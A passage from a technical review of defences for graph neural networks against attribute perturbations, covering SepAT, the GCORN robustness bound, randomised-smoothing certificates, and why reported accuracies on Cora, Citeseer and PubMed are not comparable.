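Here f(X)_u is the classifier's output for node u, V_L is a set of nodes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if shifting the attributes in either direction changes the outputs. SepAT tests both directions because ReLU responds to them differently.

Penalising large weights would be simpler but would not work. In a simplified network, halving all the weights halves the effect of the attack, but it also halves the gap between the scores of the right class and the other classes, so the same attack still succeeds.

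| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary training | 82.7% | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| Clean, SepAT | 82.2% | 68.2% | 75.9% |
| SepAttack, ordinary training | 16.0% | 15.4% | 40.6% |
| SepAttack, SepAT | 41.3% | 33.2% | 42.6% |

Mafi and colleagues measured what they call "worst-case" accuracies using only SepAttack at one budget, so another attack of the same size could do more damage. They also did not test SepAT against attacks designed to avoid its penalty. Even with SepAT, a GCN on Cora lost half its accuracy under attack.

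On PubMed, the defence gained 2.0 points under attack and lost 2.2 on clean data. Mafi and colleagues suggest that SepAT protects the most sensitive combination of features but not the pattern across nodes, which they think causes about three quarters of the damage there. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the penalty, because ΔX contains both the combination and the pattern. The number of labels may also explain the result. If V_L is the set of labelled papers, as the notation suggests, the penalty covers only 0.3% of PubMed's papers, compared with 5.2% of Cora's.

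### GCORN: limiting how far the output can move

Results against one attack do not guarantee anything about the next. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* instead derives a limit that does not depend on the attack. It defines a network's vulnerability as the probability that a change to the input smaller than ε moves the output by more than σ. For changes to the attributes of a GCN, one version of the theorem limits this probability to

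γ = ε · ŵ · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ / σ.

The norm ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a weight matrix. The quantity ŵ is the largest total weight of all walks of L − 1 steps from any single node.

In the four-neighbour graph without self-edges, ŵ is 1. If the norms of both weight matrices are also 1, then for ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 the limit γ is 0.2, so at most 20% of such changes can move the output by more than 0.5. For ε = 1, the size of one false word in Cora, γ is 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no useful limit for a change that large.

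The paper concludes that denser graphs are more vulnerable, but the formula suggests that vulnerability depends more on how unevenly the number of neighbours varies across nodes. If every node has the same number of neighbours, ŵ is 1, however large that number is. ŵ is 2 for a two-layer network on a star with four outer nodes, because the centre has many more links than its neighbours.

GCORN, the model that follows from the theorem, is a GCN with nearly orthonormal weight matrices. The columns of an orthonormal matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so multiplying by it never makes a vector longer. Abbahaddou describes how training moves each weight matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one. This keeps the norms in the theorem small, although it does not fix them at 1. It also prevents the network from amplifying one combination of features far more than the rest,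 which is the weakness that SepAttack exploits.

The guarantee covers the output as a whole. It does not promise that a particular paper will keep its predicted class.

### Certificates for single predictions

A robustness certificate is a proof that changing any r or fewer attribute entries cannot alter the class that a given model predicts for a given node. Certificates exist for both node attributes and edges, and *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* names randomised smoothing as one way to obtain them.

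A simple form of smoothing makes many copies of the attribute matrix, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. If two matrices differ in r entries, the deletions remove all the differences with probability pʳ, and the classifier then receives the same input from both. The share of votes for any class can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ.

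If p is 0.9 and a class wins 95% of the votes, five changed entries can lower its share by at most 41 points, to 54%, so it keeps its majority. Six could lower it to 48%, so the certificate covers five changes. A copied row in Cora changes about 36 entries, far more than the certificate covers. If p were 0.99, 36 changes could lower the share by at most 30 points, but most papers would have no words left in a typical copy, and the vote would depend almost entirely on the links.

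The certificate also works when the false entries are already present. If the observed matrix contains at most r false entries, the clean matrix is within r changes of it, so the prediction is the same as it would be on clean data. That prediction may still be wrong. This reasoning requires the same trained classifier in both cases, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

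The reported accuracies come from different tests, even when the network is Cora:

| Study | Corruption | When | GCN, clean | GCN, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Copied rows | Before training | 81.26% | 69.06% |
| Shen and colleagues | Added Gaussian noise | Before training | 82.19% | 62.57% |
| Mafi and colleagues | Smooth shift of every node | After training | 82.7% | 16.0% |

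The data splits also differ. Shen and colleagues trained on 10% of the papers in each network, which for PubMed means nearly 2,000 labels instead of the usual 60. They kept only the largest connected component of each graph.

Similar tests of the same method can give different results. With Gaussian attributes at 30% of Cora's nodes, AirGNN classified 47.0% of all test nodes correctly in its designers' experiments and 58.51% in those of Jin and colleagues. This gap of more than 11 points is larger than most differences between competing defences.

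ACGMAE's 81.01% on noisy Cora therefore does not show that it is better than MAGNET, which scored 79.07% or 76.81% after injection. Shen and colleagues included neither MAGNET nor AirGNN in their main comparison. An easy and fair test of the repair step would be to run feature propagation on the same corrupted matrix with MAGNET's mask and pass the result to the same GCN. Any difference in accuracy would then come from how the two methods fill in the flagged entries.
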